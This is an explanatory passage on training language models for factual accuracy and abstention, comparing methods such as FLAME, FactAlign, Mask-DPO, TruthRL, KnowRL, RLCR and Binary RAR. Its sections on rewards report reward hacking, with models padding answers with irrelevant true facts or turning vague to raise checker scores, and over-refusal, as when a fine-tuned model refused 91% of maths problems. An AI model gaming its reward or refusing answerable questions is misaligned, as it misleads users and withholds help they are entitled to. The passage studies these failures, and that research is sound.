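If answers are ranked by precision, the short answer wins both of its comparisons, so two of the three preference pairs would train the model to write three safe claims and stop. Most readers would learn far more from the careful long answer. The last column uses VeriScore's rule for combining precision with detail, which ranks the careful long answer first when the target K is 20 claims.

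This rule has its own drawback, because it also ranks the careless long answer, with eight false claims, above the short answer, with none. The ranking depends on the target, K. The two answers tie at 0.75 if K is 5, and the short answer ranks first overall if K is 3.

Another way to compare the answers is to score one point for each true claim and subtract c points for each false one. The careful long answer then scores 18 − 2c, the careless one 12 − 8c, and the short one 3. The careful answer scores highest unless a false claim does more harm than 7.5 true claims do good. The careless answer beats the short one only if c is below about 1.1. Detail has to carry some weight, but the right amount depends on how much an error harms the reader.

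FactTune with Wikipedia scoring avoided the problem in practice, probably because all the sampled answers were short paragraphs of similar length. The problem did appear with confidence scoring. Llama 1 biographies had slightly higher precision after training on confidence-scored pairs than on Wikipedia-scored pairs (81.9% versus 81.2%), but contained a third fewer true claims (9.7 versus 14.5).

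### FLAME: keeping to what the model has learned

Training a model to prefer answers written with retrieved documents can make it less accurate when it writes without them. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2 7B. Before any fine-tuning, the model's biographies had a precision of 39%, or 55% with retrieved documents in its prompt. The researchers then trained it with DPO, using the biographies written with documents as the preferred answers and those written without as the rejected ones. Without documents, the trained model's precision was 23.5%, and false claims rose from 22 to 35 per biography. When the model wrote both answers in each pair without documents and FActScore chose the preferred one, precision was 41.6%.

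Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar facts in the preferred answers. Gekhman and colleagues had raised this risk for preference data but had not tested it.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, obtained a similar result with Llama 3.1 8B. Training on pairs in which only the preferred answer was written with a reference document in the prompt lowered the share of accurate sentences from 49% to 39%, and the model wrote more than twice as many sentences. They suspect that the mismatch between the two prompts caused the damage. The experiments do not separate this explanation from the one about unfamiliar facts, but both have the same remedy, which is to have the model write both answers itself from the same prompt. Pairs written by a different model, InternLM2-7B, raised accuracy to 59%, compared with 78% for pairs written by Llama itself.

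FLAME applies this lesson to a general assistant, which also has to write stories and give advice. It first prompts a model to sort instructions into those that need factual answers, such as a brief history of coffee, and those that do not, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. In supervised fine-tuning, the example answers to instructions that do not need facts are written by people. For fact-seeking instructions, the pretrained model writes the examples from its own knowledge, given five similar instructions with human answers to show the format.

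In the DPO stage, the fine-tuned model writes four answers to each instruction and judges which ones follow it best. These judgments supply ordinary preference pairs. For fact-seeking instructions, a fact checker with access to retrieved documents supplies further pairs, in which the most precise answer is preferred to the least precise. Lin and colleagues discard a factuality pair if its two answers differ in helpfulness by more than half a point on a scale of one to five. In the three-answer example, this filter would probably discard the pair made up of the short answer and the careless long one.

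FLAME was tested on Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those of a model given standard fine-tuning and DPO.

| Training of Llama 2 70B | Win rate against standard training | Precision on biographies | True / false claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning and DPO | 50% | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| Standard fine-tuning, then factuality pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 |
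| FLAME | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 |

Factuality pairs alone made the model more accurate but less helpful. FLAME improved accuracy by about as much without reducing helpfulness. Sorting the instructions mainly improved helpfulness. Without sorting, DPO with both sets of pairs gave slightly higher precision but won 47% of comparisons instead of 52%.

FLAME recovered only part of the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning had removed. The pretrained model reached a precision of 53% when shown five example biographies, and fine-tuning on human answers lowered this to 45%. None of the fine-tuned models reached 53% again, although they wrote longer biographies with more true claims.

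### Labels for single sentences

One label for a whole answer is a crude signal because most answers mix true and false sentences. An answer's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its sentences, each given the text before it. So when DPO raises the probability of a preferred answer and lowers that of a rejected one, it tends to make false sentences in the preferred answer more likely and true sentences in the rejected answer less likely. If the careful long answer is preferred to the careless one and each sentence contains one claim, DPO makes two false sentences more likely and 12 true sentences less likely, so 14 of the 40 sentences move in the wrong direction.

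Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, addressed this with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. KTO needs no pairs. Each answer has a label, good or bad, and training maximises:

sigmoid(β(r − z)) for a good answer, sigmoid(β(z − r)) for a bad one

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its original one, and z is the model's average drift from its starting point. Training aims to push r above z for good answers and below z for bad ones. Because each label applies to one answer rather than a pair, the same formula works for single sentences. DPO is harder to adapt to single sentences because it needs pairs, and the sentences of two different answers don't match up.

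FactAlign labels both whole answers and individual sentences. A whole answer is good if its combined score for precision and detail exceeds 0.75, with a target of 100 claims. With a target of 20, this rule would accept only the careful long answer in the example. A sentence is good only if the evidence supports every claim in it, so the true sentences in a bad answer still get good labels. The sentence-level loss has twice the weight of the answer-level loss. Huang and Chen trained the model for three rounds, and before each round the current model answered a new set of questions.

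| Model | Combined score | Precision | Claims per answer | False claims per answer (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B → with FactAlign | 61.7 → 86.5 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 67 → 135 | 15 → 28 |
| Llama 3 8B → with FactAlign | 80.0 → 87.3 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 122 → 133 | 34 → 29 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Gemma's large gain came almost entirely from writing twice as much, and the number of false claims in its average answer nearly doubled. The test prompts asked for as much detail as possible, so longer answers were appropriate, but a reader who minds any error would be worse off with the trained model. After training, Llama 3 made more claims in total and fewer false ones, which such a reader would welcome too.

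The sentence labels improved accuracy. After one round of training, precision was 78% with them and 73% without. Huang and Chen could also adjust the balance between precision and detail by changing how many training examples they labelled by precision and how many by detail.

In Mask-DPO, a variant of DPO by Gu and colleagues, the model writes several answers and an automatic annotator marks each sentence as true or false. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of true sentences form the pair. The loss has the same form as in DPO but includes only the true sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected one. In the pair above, Mask-DPO would make the careful answer's 18 true sentences more likely and the careless answer's eight false ones less likely, and would leave the other 14 sentences out of the loss.

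Training Llama 3.1 8B in this way raised the share of accurate sentences from 49.2% to 77.5% on questions about new topics, while plain DPO on the same kind of data reached 68.4%. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the annotator that measured the results had also labelled the training data. On FActScore, which was not used in training, the model improved from 19.4% to 25.6% and plain DPO reached 23.4%, so the mask's advantage over plain DPO was about two percentage points instead of nine.

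Mask-DPO raised precision on biographies, a task absent from its training data, from 30.3% to 39.4%. False claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but true claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The method chooses its preference pairs by the share of true sentences in each answer and doesn't account for detail, so it can still favour a short answer over a better long one.

Gu and colleagues also argue that the training changed the model's knowledge. If DPO only made existing good answers more probable, the untrained model should match the trained one given many attempts. When they took the best of 256 answers to each question, the untrained model reached 81% and the trained one 94%. This is weak evidence of new knowledge, because the same annotator picked the best answers and a model can raise its share of true sentences by omitting doubtful ones.

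Training on more topics, with fewer questions about each, gave higher accuracy in one comparison. With a third of the data, one question about each of 2,682 topics gave 69% accuracy, while three questions about each of 894 topics gave 65%.

### Where the judgment of truth comes from

The methods so far rely on automatic judges, mainly because human ones are expensive. Checking the 2,880 training biographies in FactTune by hand would take more than 400 hours and cost over $11,000. A developer who wanted fresh answers for each round of training would have to pay for checking again every round.

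| Source of the preference | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| People who check the claims | About $4 and nine minutes per biography | Too slow and expensive to repeat as the model changes; hurried raters miss errors |
| Retrieval from Wikipedia or the web | Model calls to split the answer, find evidence and check each claim | Marks a true claim as unsupported if the evidence is missing; works poorly on niche topics |
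| The model's own confidence | Model calls to write the questions, plus 20 short answers per claim | Gives high scores to errors that the model repeats consistently; discourages true but uncertain details |

In FactTune, retrieval gave better results than confidence scoring. Llama 2 reached a precision of 88% on biographies and 81% on medical questions when trained on pairs scored against Wikipedia, compared with at most 80% and 71% when trained on pairs scored by confidence. Confidence scoring is most useful where no good reference text exists. However, it requires 400 sampled answers for a biography with 20 claims, and the method still used GPT-3.5 to extract the claims and write the questions.

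Confidence scoring had one advantage in style. GPT-4 rated the confidence-trained Llama models' answers more fluent than the fine-tuned starting model's in at least 75% of cases, but rated the Wikipedia-trained model's answers more fluent in only 33%. In the earlier version of the study, Tian and colleagues noticed that FactTune biographies sometimes listed accurate facts out of chronological order, which a score based only on true claims does not penalise.

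The results from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. They come from models with 2 to 70 billion parameters that are far behind current ones, and even the best of them left several false claims in a typical long answer. In 2026, Amatya and colleagues could only partly reproduce the results of FLAME and FactAlign.

Later work also moved away from fixed data. FactAlign had already raised Gemma's combined score from 77 after one round to 87 after three rounds with fresh answers, while repeated training on the same answers made the model worse. Many newer methods therefore use on-policy reinforcement learning.

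## What should a model earn for a right answer, a wrong answer and “I don't know”?

Developers who want a model to abstain have to make abstaining score better on average than answering, but only on questions that the model would probably get wrong. The scores for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know" determine how likely an answer must be to be right before it is worth giving.

### The confidence threshold

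Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is better than the 0 for abstaining only if:

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. To set a particular threshold, a developer can use a penalty of L = t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues use thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A threshold of 0 means no penalty, so guessing never loses points. The table shows the average score for answering under the other three thresholds, at different chances of being right.

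| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score at 60% | Score at 80% | Score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer under the first two penalties and abstain under the third. The required penalty rises steeply as the threshold approaches 100%, reaching 99 at a threshold of 99%.

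A developer can create the same incentive without a penalty, by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t points for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 75% credit, answering pays only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. For any three scores, the threshold is:

t = (abstain − wrong) / (right − wrong)

Adding the same number to all three scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves t unchanged.

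The formula makes published rewards comparable. Two of the schemes below, TruthRL and KnowRL, are recent methods for training models to abstain.

| Scheme | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 |

It also explains why the model that Kang and colleagues trained guessed when abstaining lost as many points as an error, but abstained when it lost none. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so the threshold was 0 in the first case and 3/5 in the second. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so it lost 1.75 points on average.

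The same rule applies to each claim in a long answer. If a true claim earns one point and a false one loses c points, a claim is worth including only if its chance of being true exceeds c/(1 + c).

No single threshold suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit.

### What a ranking leaves open

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is compatible with any confidence threshold for answering between 0 and 1. John Schulman described a similar weakness in comparisons between answers in his 2023 talk, reported by The Decoder. He said that fine-tuning on examples can teach a model to express doubt or question a premise, but reinforcement learning has to teach it when to do so. He argued that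 this requires a reward that reflects how much better one answer is than another, which a ranking does not.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers reflects how consistently raters prefer one to the other. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a right answer to "I don't know", and 95% prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. Both gaps are then ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, so the threshold, the confidence above which answering earns more on average than "I don't know", is 50%, whether the question is about a film title or a drug dose. If the danger of a wrong dose made 99% of raters prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer, the threshold would rise only to 61%. For a threshold of 90%, raters would have to prefer the wrong answer only about once in 300 billion comparisons. Developers who want a high threshold therefore have to set the scores directly.

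Direct scores can also cover hedged answers such as "I think it was 1955, but I'm not certain". The values in this example are only illustrative:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | −3 |
| Hedged answer | 0.5 | −1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that its answer is right, the model does best by abstaining when p is below 67%, hedging when p is between 67% and 80%, and answering plainly when p is above 80%. The lower boundary is the point where the expected reward for hedging, 0.5p − (1 − p), rises above the zero earned by abstaining. Both boundaries depend on the sizes of the rewards, so a ranking of the five outcomes would not be enough to set them.

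### Learning to abstain from a group of answers

TruthRL and KnowRL both use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an on-policy method in which the model answers each question several times. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

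Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, giving six wrong answers and abstaining twice. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, all eight responses earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about which response was better. If one of the wrong answers had been right, the other seven responses would all have had the same negative advantage, and training would have discouraged the abstentions as strongly as the errors. Replacing −1 with 0 would make no difference, because the advantage calculation cancels such changes.

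If an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, the two abstentions in the original group have an advantage of 1.7 and the six wrong answers −0.6, so training favours abstaining. In general, these scores make abstention more probable when a group contains more wrong answers than right ones, and less probable when it contains more right ones. This is the same threshold of 1/2 as before, with p estimated from the group's answers.

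In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this three-way reward on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the models on questions from CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and used a language model to judge the answers. The table gives Llama's results on CRAG with retrieved documents in the prompt. The abstention rate is 100% minus the rates of right and wrong answers.

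| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuned to imitate right answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 or −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL (1, 0 or −1) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL more than halved the wrong answers and produced more right ones. The two-way reward produced the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention. Per 100 questions, TruthRL produced 3.7 fewer right answers than the two-way reward, but also 20.1 fewer wrong ones. TruthRL is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

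The increase in right answers depended on the documents. Without them, Llama's wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, while its right answers fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%. The training had taught the model when to say "I don't know", but the facts it could recall were much the same as before.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which amounts to moving the threshold.

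| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/4 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1/2 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 3/4 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that 0 is the best choice, but their measure of success, right answers minus wrong answers, already has a threshold of 1/2 built in. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model trained with 0.5 scores 3 points per 100 questions, compared with −2 for the model trained with 0. The experiment does show that the reward works as a control, since a higher threshold led to fewer errors and more abstentions.

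### Estimating what the model knows

Another option is to test before training which questions a model can answer, and to reward abstention only on the others. Wei and colleagues tried this as an addition to TruthRL. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and classed the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was right. On those questions, abstaining earned 1 and any other response earned −1.

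Adding this to the two-way reward lowered Llama's wrong answers on CRAG from 39.5% to 30.6%, but adding it to the three-way reward raised them from 19.4% to 21.9%. Wei and colleagues attribute the increase to the estimate being fixed, since what the model can answer changes during training. The cutoff is also very lenient, because a question counts as known if the model gets it right once in 256 attempts, a success rate of about 0.4%. The ordinary three-way reward needs no such label, because each new group of answers provides a fresh estimate.

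### KnowRL: rewarding refusals and checking the reasoning

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to reasoning models. A right final answer earns 2 points, a refusal earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. GPT-4o-mini also splits the reasoning into single facts and compares them with a knowledge base, and the share of supported facts, from 0 to 1, is added to the reward. A third term rewards the correct output format.

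The fact term can move the threshold away from 2/3. If all the facts in the reasoning behind an answer are supported, and the reasoning behind a refusal states no facts and so scores 0, answering has the higher expected reward once the chance of being right exceeds 1/3. A model could then earn more by stating true facts before a doubtful answer than by refusing.

Ren and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The number of right answers stayed at five. The model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 2.1% to 2.8%.

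Most of the improvement came from the three scores for the final answer. On SimpleQA, the model gave 60.7% wrong answers when trained with just the format and answer terms, only three points more than when the fact term was included. With the fact term but not the answer scores, it gave 80.7%. On a Chinese version of the test, the model made fewer errors without the fact term (41.0%) than with it (58.3%).

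When Ren and colleagues changed the score for refusing from 1 to −1, wrong answers stayed at 78.7%. Refusals rose early in training and later fell, as the model returned to guessing. With refusals and errors both scored −1, the confidence threshold for answering is 0, so the reward favors guessing, although Ren and colleagues describe the behavior as reward hacking.

### Telling the model the penalty

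TruthRL and KnowRL each build one threshold into the model, although the harm an error does varies from question to question. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" evaluations, which state the scoring rule in the prompt. For example, a right answer may earn 1 point, an error 0 and an abstention 0.75. A good model should then answer when its chance of being right is above 75% and abstain otherwise. A talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls this "behavioral calibration". Evaluators can test it by raising the penalty for errors and checking whether the model abstains more.

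In the four-model experiment described earlier, Kalai and colleagues also ran SimpleQA with the rule in the prompt. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. The table gives the average score per question when a wrong answer loses 1 point. The consistency check makes a model abstain if its two answers disagree.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with consistency check |
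|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped all four models, but they still answered too often. Without the consistency check, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher. Overconfidence is the likely cause, because the prompt stated the penalty.

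Open rubrics are mainly meant to stop tests from discouraging methods that reduce errors. The consistency check lowered accuracy on ordinary SimpleQA, but once the prompt stated the scoring rule, it improved every model's score at every penalty above zero. Scores also improved at a penalty of zero, where the score is plain accuracy, but there Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers, since abstaining could no longer help. A developer would therefore gain on both measures only with a system that switches between the two procedures according to the stated rule.

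Open rubrics are easier to use in tests than in conversation. Users rarely specify a threshold, so the model usually has to infer from the question how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that tests with hidden penalties suited to each context could measure how well a model makes that judgment. They also note that their three outcomes (right, wrong and "I don't know") leave out hedged answers.

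### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also give its best answer along with a probability of being right, and leave the threshold to the user. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Mehul Damani and colleagues, introduced a method of this kind in 2025, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). After reasoning, the model produces an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is:

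R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate probability forecasts are. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence but only 0.19 at 10%. The reward penalises needless doubt about right answers as well as confident errors, as MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* explains.

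If an answer's true chance of being right is p and the model states a confidence of q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, so the model earns the most by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some scoring rules for probabilities don't keep both incentives. If the developer replaced the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one, it would subtract −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence would then earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. It could do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

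The RLCR reward is a rescaled average score across users whose confidence thresholds, t, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each user sees the answer if the model's stated confidence, q, exceeds their threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. The average score is 1 − (1 − q)²/2 when the model's answer is right and (1 − q²)/2 when it is wrong. Doubling these figures and subtracting 1 gives the RLCR reward exactly. Training with it therefore prepares a model for every threshold, with equal weight on each.

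Damani and colleagues report that RLCR improves both accuracy and calibration, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong rewards often make calibration worse. The method's practical value depends on how the confidence figure is used. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. They argue that it may be better to withhold such answers, because some users disregard low-confidence warnings.

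### Do these rewards make models refuse too much?

The main objection to rewarding abstention is that models will learn to refuse questions they could have answered, since refusing is easy to learn and never produces a factual error. A high refusal rate alone doesn't show this, because a refusal is excessive only if the model's chance of being right was above the threshold that suits the question. By this standard, the KnowRL model that refused 41% of SimpleQA questions refused far too few. It was right on fewer than 3% of the questions it attempted, but even with the largest possible bonus for true facts, its reward made answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right was at least 33%.

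Wei and colleagues provide better evidence of excessive refusal. They fine-tuned Llama to imitate "I don't know" on the training questions it had never answered correctly. When they tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to the training, it refused 91% of them and its accuracy fell from 83% to 2%. Refusals don't explain the whole loss, because fine-tuning on right answers alone also lowered accuracy, to 16%. A model trained with TruthRL refused 3% of the problems and solved 85%.

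The KnowRL results also show a subtler failure, in which a model refuses more often without getting better at choosing which questions to refuse. Ren and colleagues trained a second reasoning model, Skywork-OR1-7B, and averaged its results over five attempts at each question. On the Chinese version of SimpleQA, its refusals rose from 35% to 68%. Wrong answers fell from 58% to 28%, but right answers also fell, from about 7% to 3%. Accuracy on the questions it attempted went from 11.0% to 10.3%. This did little harm in a model that was nearly always wrong, but the same change in a more knowledgeable model would discard many good answers.

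TruthRL did better on this measure. With documents, Llama's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 53% to 74%, so it abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time. The drawback was greater for Qwen without documents, which abstained on 66% of the CRAG questions after training, up from 21%. Its right answers fell from 30.6% to 24.9% and its wrong ones from 48.1% to 8.7%. Users who can easily spot and discard a wrong answer might prefer the untrained model.

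The mix of training questions also matters. In a small experiment described in the blog post *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, kalomaze trained Qwen3-8B with a reward model built from preference pairs. The preferred answers expressed doubt about invented researchers and confidence about famous real ones, while the rejected answers about real researchers falsely denied knowing them. The model still became more likely at first to deny knowing real people. The training prompts contained unequal numbers of real and invented researchers, and the reward had no upper limit. kalomaze fixed the problem by balancing the prompts and rewarding scores typical of the preferred answers instead of ever higher ones.

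Making a model answer questions it would normally decline can show whether it abstains too often. Kalai and colleagues in effect did this with GPT-5-mini, which normally abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions but on fewer than 2% when told in the prompt that errors carried no penalty. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so most of the abstentions were justified for any user who wants an answer to be more likely right than wrong.

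## What happens when an automatic fact checker rewards long answers?

A short answer is right, wrong or missing, so three scores are enough to reward it, but the reward for a long answer has to combine verdicts on many claims. Training on such a reward usually makes answers more accurate, but the model also learns other ways to raise its score. It may write less, become vague, or add true claims that have nothing to do with the question.

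### The training loop

A claim checker such as VeriScore can score answers during on-policy training. In each round, it checks every claim in the model's latest answers, a formula converts the results into a reward for each answer, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more probable. Because the model writes new answers each round, they reflect its current errors, which DPO's fixed pairs may not.

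The original VeriScore is too slow for this. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut the time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds by running its steps in parallel and using language models on 32 GPUs for the extraction and checking. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids live searches by preparing checklists and training reward models in advance. With all steps run one after another, its reward took 57 seconds to compute, compared with 235 seconds for VeriScore.

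*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes storing past verdicts and reusing them for claims with the same meaning. This removed about 85% of the searches, but the system can treat two claims as the same when they differ only in a drug's dose.

### Precision, detail and relevance

The reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed has three terms:

F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

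F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight the last two terms.

The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator. The added 1 avoids dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims, and it lowers the score of very short answers. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.5 and an answer with 50 scores 0.98. The second term rewards detail, because the easiest way to raise precision is to state only a few safe facts. The logarithm makes each further claim add less, from 0.69λ for the first to 0.05λ for the twentieth.

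The third term is meant to keep answers relevant. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The first two terms rewarded this answer because it was precise and detailed.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering. They first fine-tuned it on the most precise of ten answers to each prompt, then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 other prompts. Across six tests, the average hallucination rate fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose by 23%. These figures are for a model trained without the detail term (λ = 0). The table shows each term's effect, with GPT-4o judging which answers were better.

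| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
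| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding both precision and detail produced the highest precision and more supported claims than rewarding precision alone, but GPT-4o rated the resulting answers lowest. The model padded them with general statements that were true but irrelevant. Adding the relevance term mostly fixed this, but raising the weight on detail to 0.1 brought the padding back.

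Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers in this experiment, so the detail term was less necessary than the relevance term. The answers may have kept their length because of the extra 1 in the denominator of the precision score.

On-policy training also contributed less than the main comparison suggests. A model trained with DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. The DPO pairs were chosen for precision without checking relevance, so the fairer comparison is with on-policy training for precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. Adding the relevance term raised that by 11 points.

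Even the main model's answers contained about 11 unsupported claims on average. The researchers used VeriScore for both training and testing, though with different models running it, and did not have people check the results.

### When one error costs the whole reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simpler rule, the binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). An answer gets a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The checker, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer in one pass without splitting it into claims. Unlike VeriScore, Binary RAR does not penalise a claim that the documents neither support nor contradict.

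They argue that partial credit encourages reward hacking. Under a continuous score, each harmless true statement raises the reward a little, even if the errors remain. In their experiments, training on VeriScore produced irrelevant facts and vague answers made up of trivially true, high-level statements. Under the binary rule, adding true statements to an answer that contains errors does not raise the reward.

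The two rules can rank the same answers differently. The table compares the three biographies used earlier and two variants of the careful one, assuming that the documents contradict every false claim.

| Answer | Supported claims | False claims | F / (T + 1) | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful long answer | 18 | 2 | 0.86 | 0 |
| The same, padded with 20 irrelevant facts | 38 | 2 | 0.93 | 0 |
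| The same, without its two errors | 18 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Careless long answer | 12 | 8 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Short answer | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

The precision term ranks the careful long answer above the short one, while Binary RAR does the reverse. Precision also rewards padding, though a relevance bonus of 0.1 for the unpadded version would be enough to rank it above the padded one again. Binary RAR gives no reward for padding, but it penalizes two errors and eight errors equally, and it gives a three-claim answer the same reward as an accurate 18-claim one.

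The exact solution of the training objective helps explain both the appeal and the danger of the binary rule. It multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so these answers keep their original proportions to one another. In the ideal case, the result is the original model with its faulty answers filtered out.

But long answers are less likely to pass the filter. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of being contradicted, 73% of three-claim answers pass and only 12% of 20-claim answers do, so filtering raises the ratio of short to long answers sixfold. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw a version of this problem when the penalty on drift was weak. The model learned to give brief, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this.

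With suitable settings, the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, which the researchers report as a 39.3% cut. Using VeriScore as the reward lowered it to 40.6%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so most of the claims the model stopped making were false.

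The same reward applies to short questions, where a right answer and "I don't know" both earn 1. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA, a test of factual recall, and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The abstract reports these as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers, but those figures are percentage points, and the relative reductions are 62% and 43%. The reward favors abstaining unless the model is 100% confident, so only the drift penalty keeps it from abstaining on everything. When told to guess, the trained model was as accurate as before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

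The evidence that a binary reward does less damage to other skills comes mainly from open-ended chat. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with Binary RAR and to 42.2 with VeriScore. Mathematics and coding changed little under either reward. However, the description of the VeriScore baseline doesn't mention the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added to prevent this kind of loss.

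It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the reward being binary. When Chen, Asai and colleagues turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a cutoff of 0.5, answer quality still suffered. They conclude that judging the response as a whole matters too. But a cutoff of 0.5 is far more lenient than a rule that allows no errors, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a binary reward from the effect of judging the whole response.

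### Rewarding what an answer should contain

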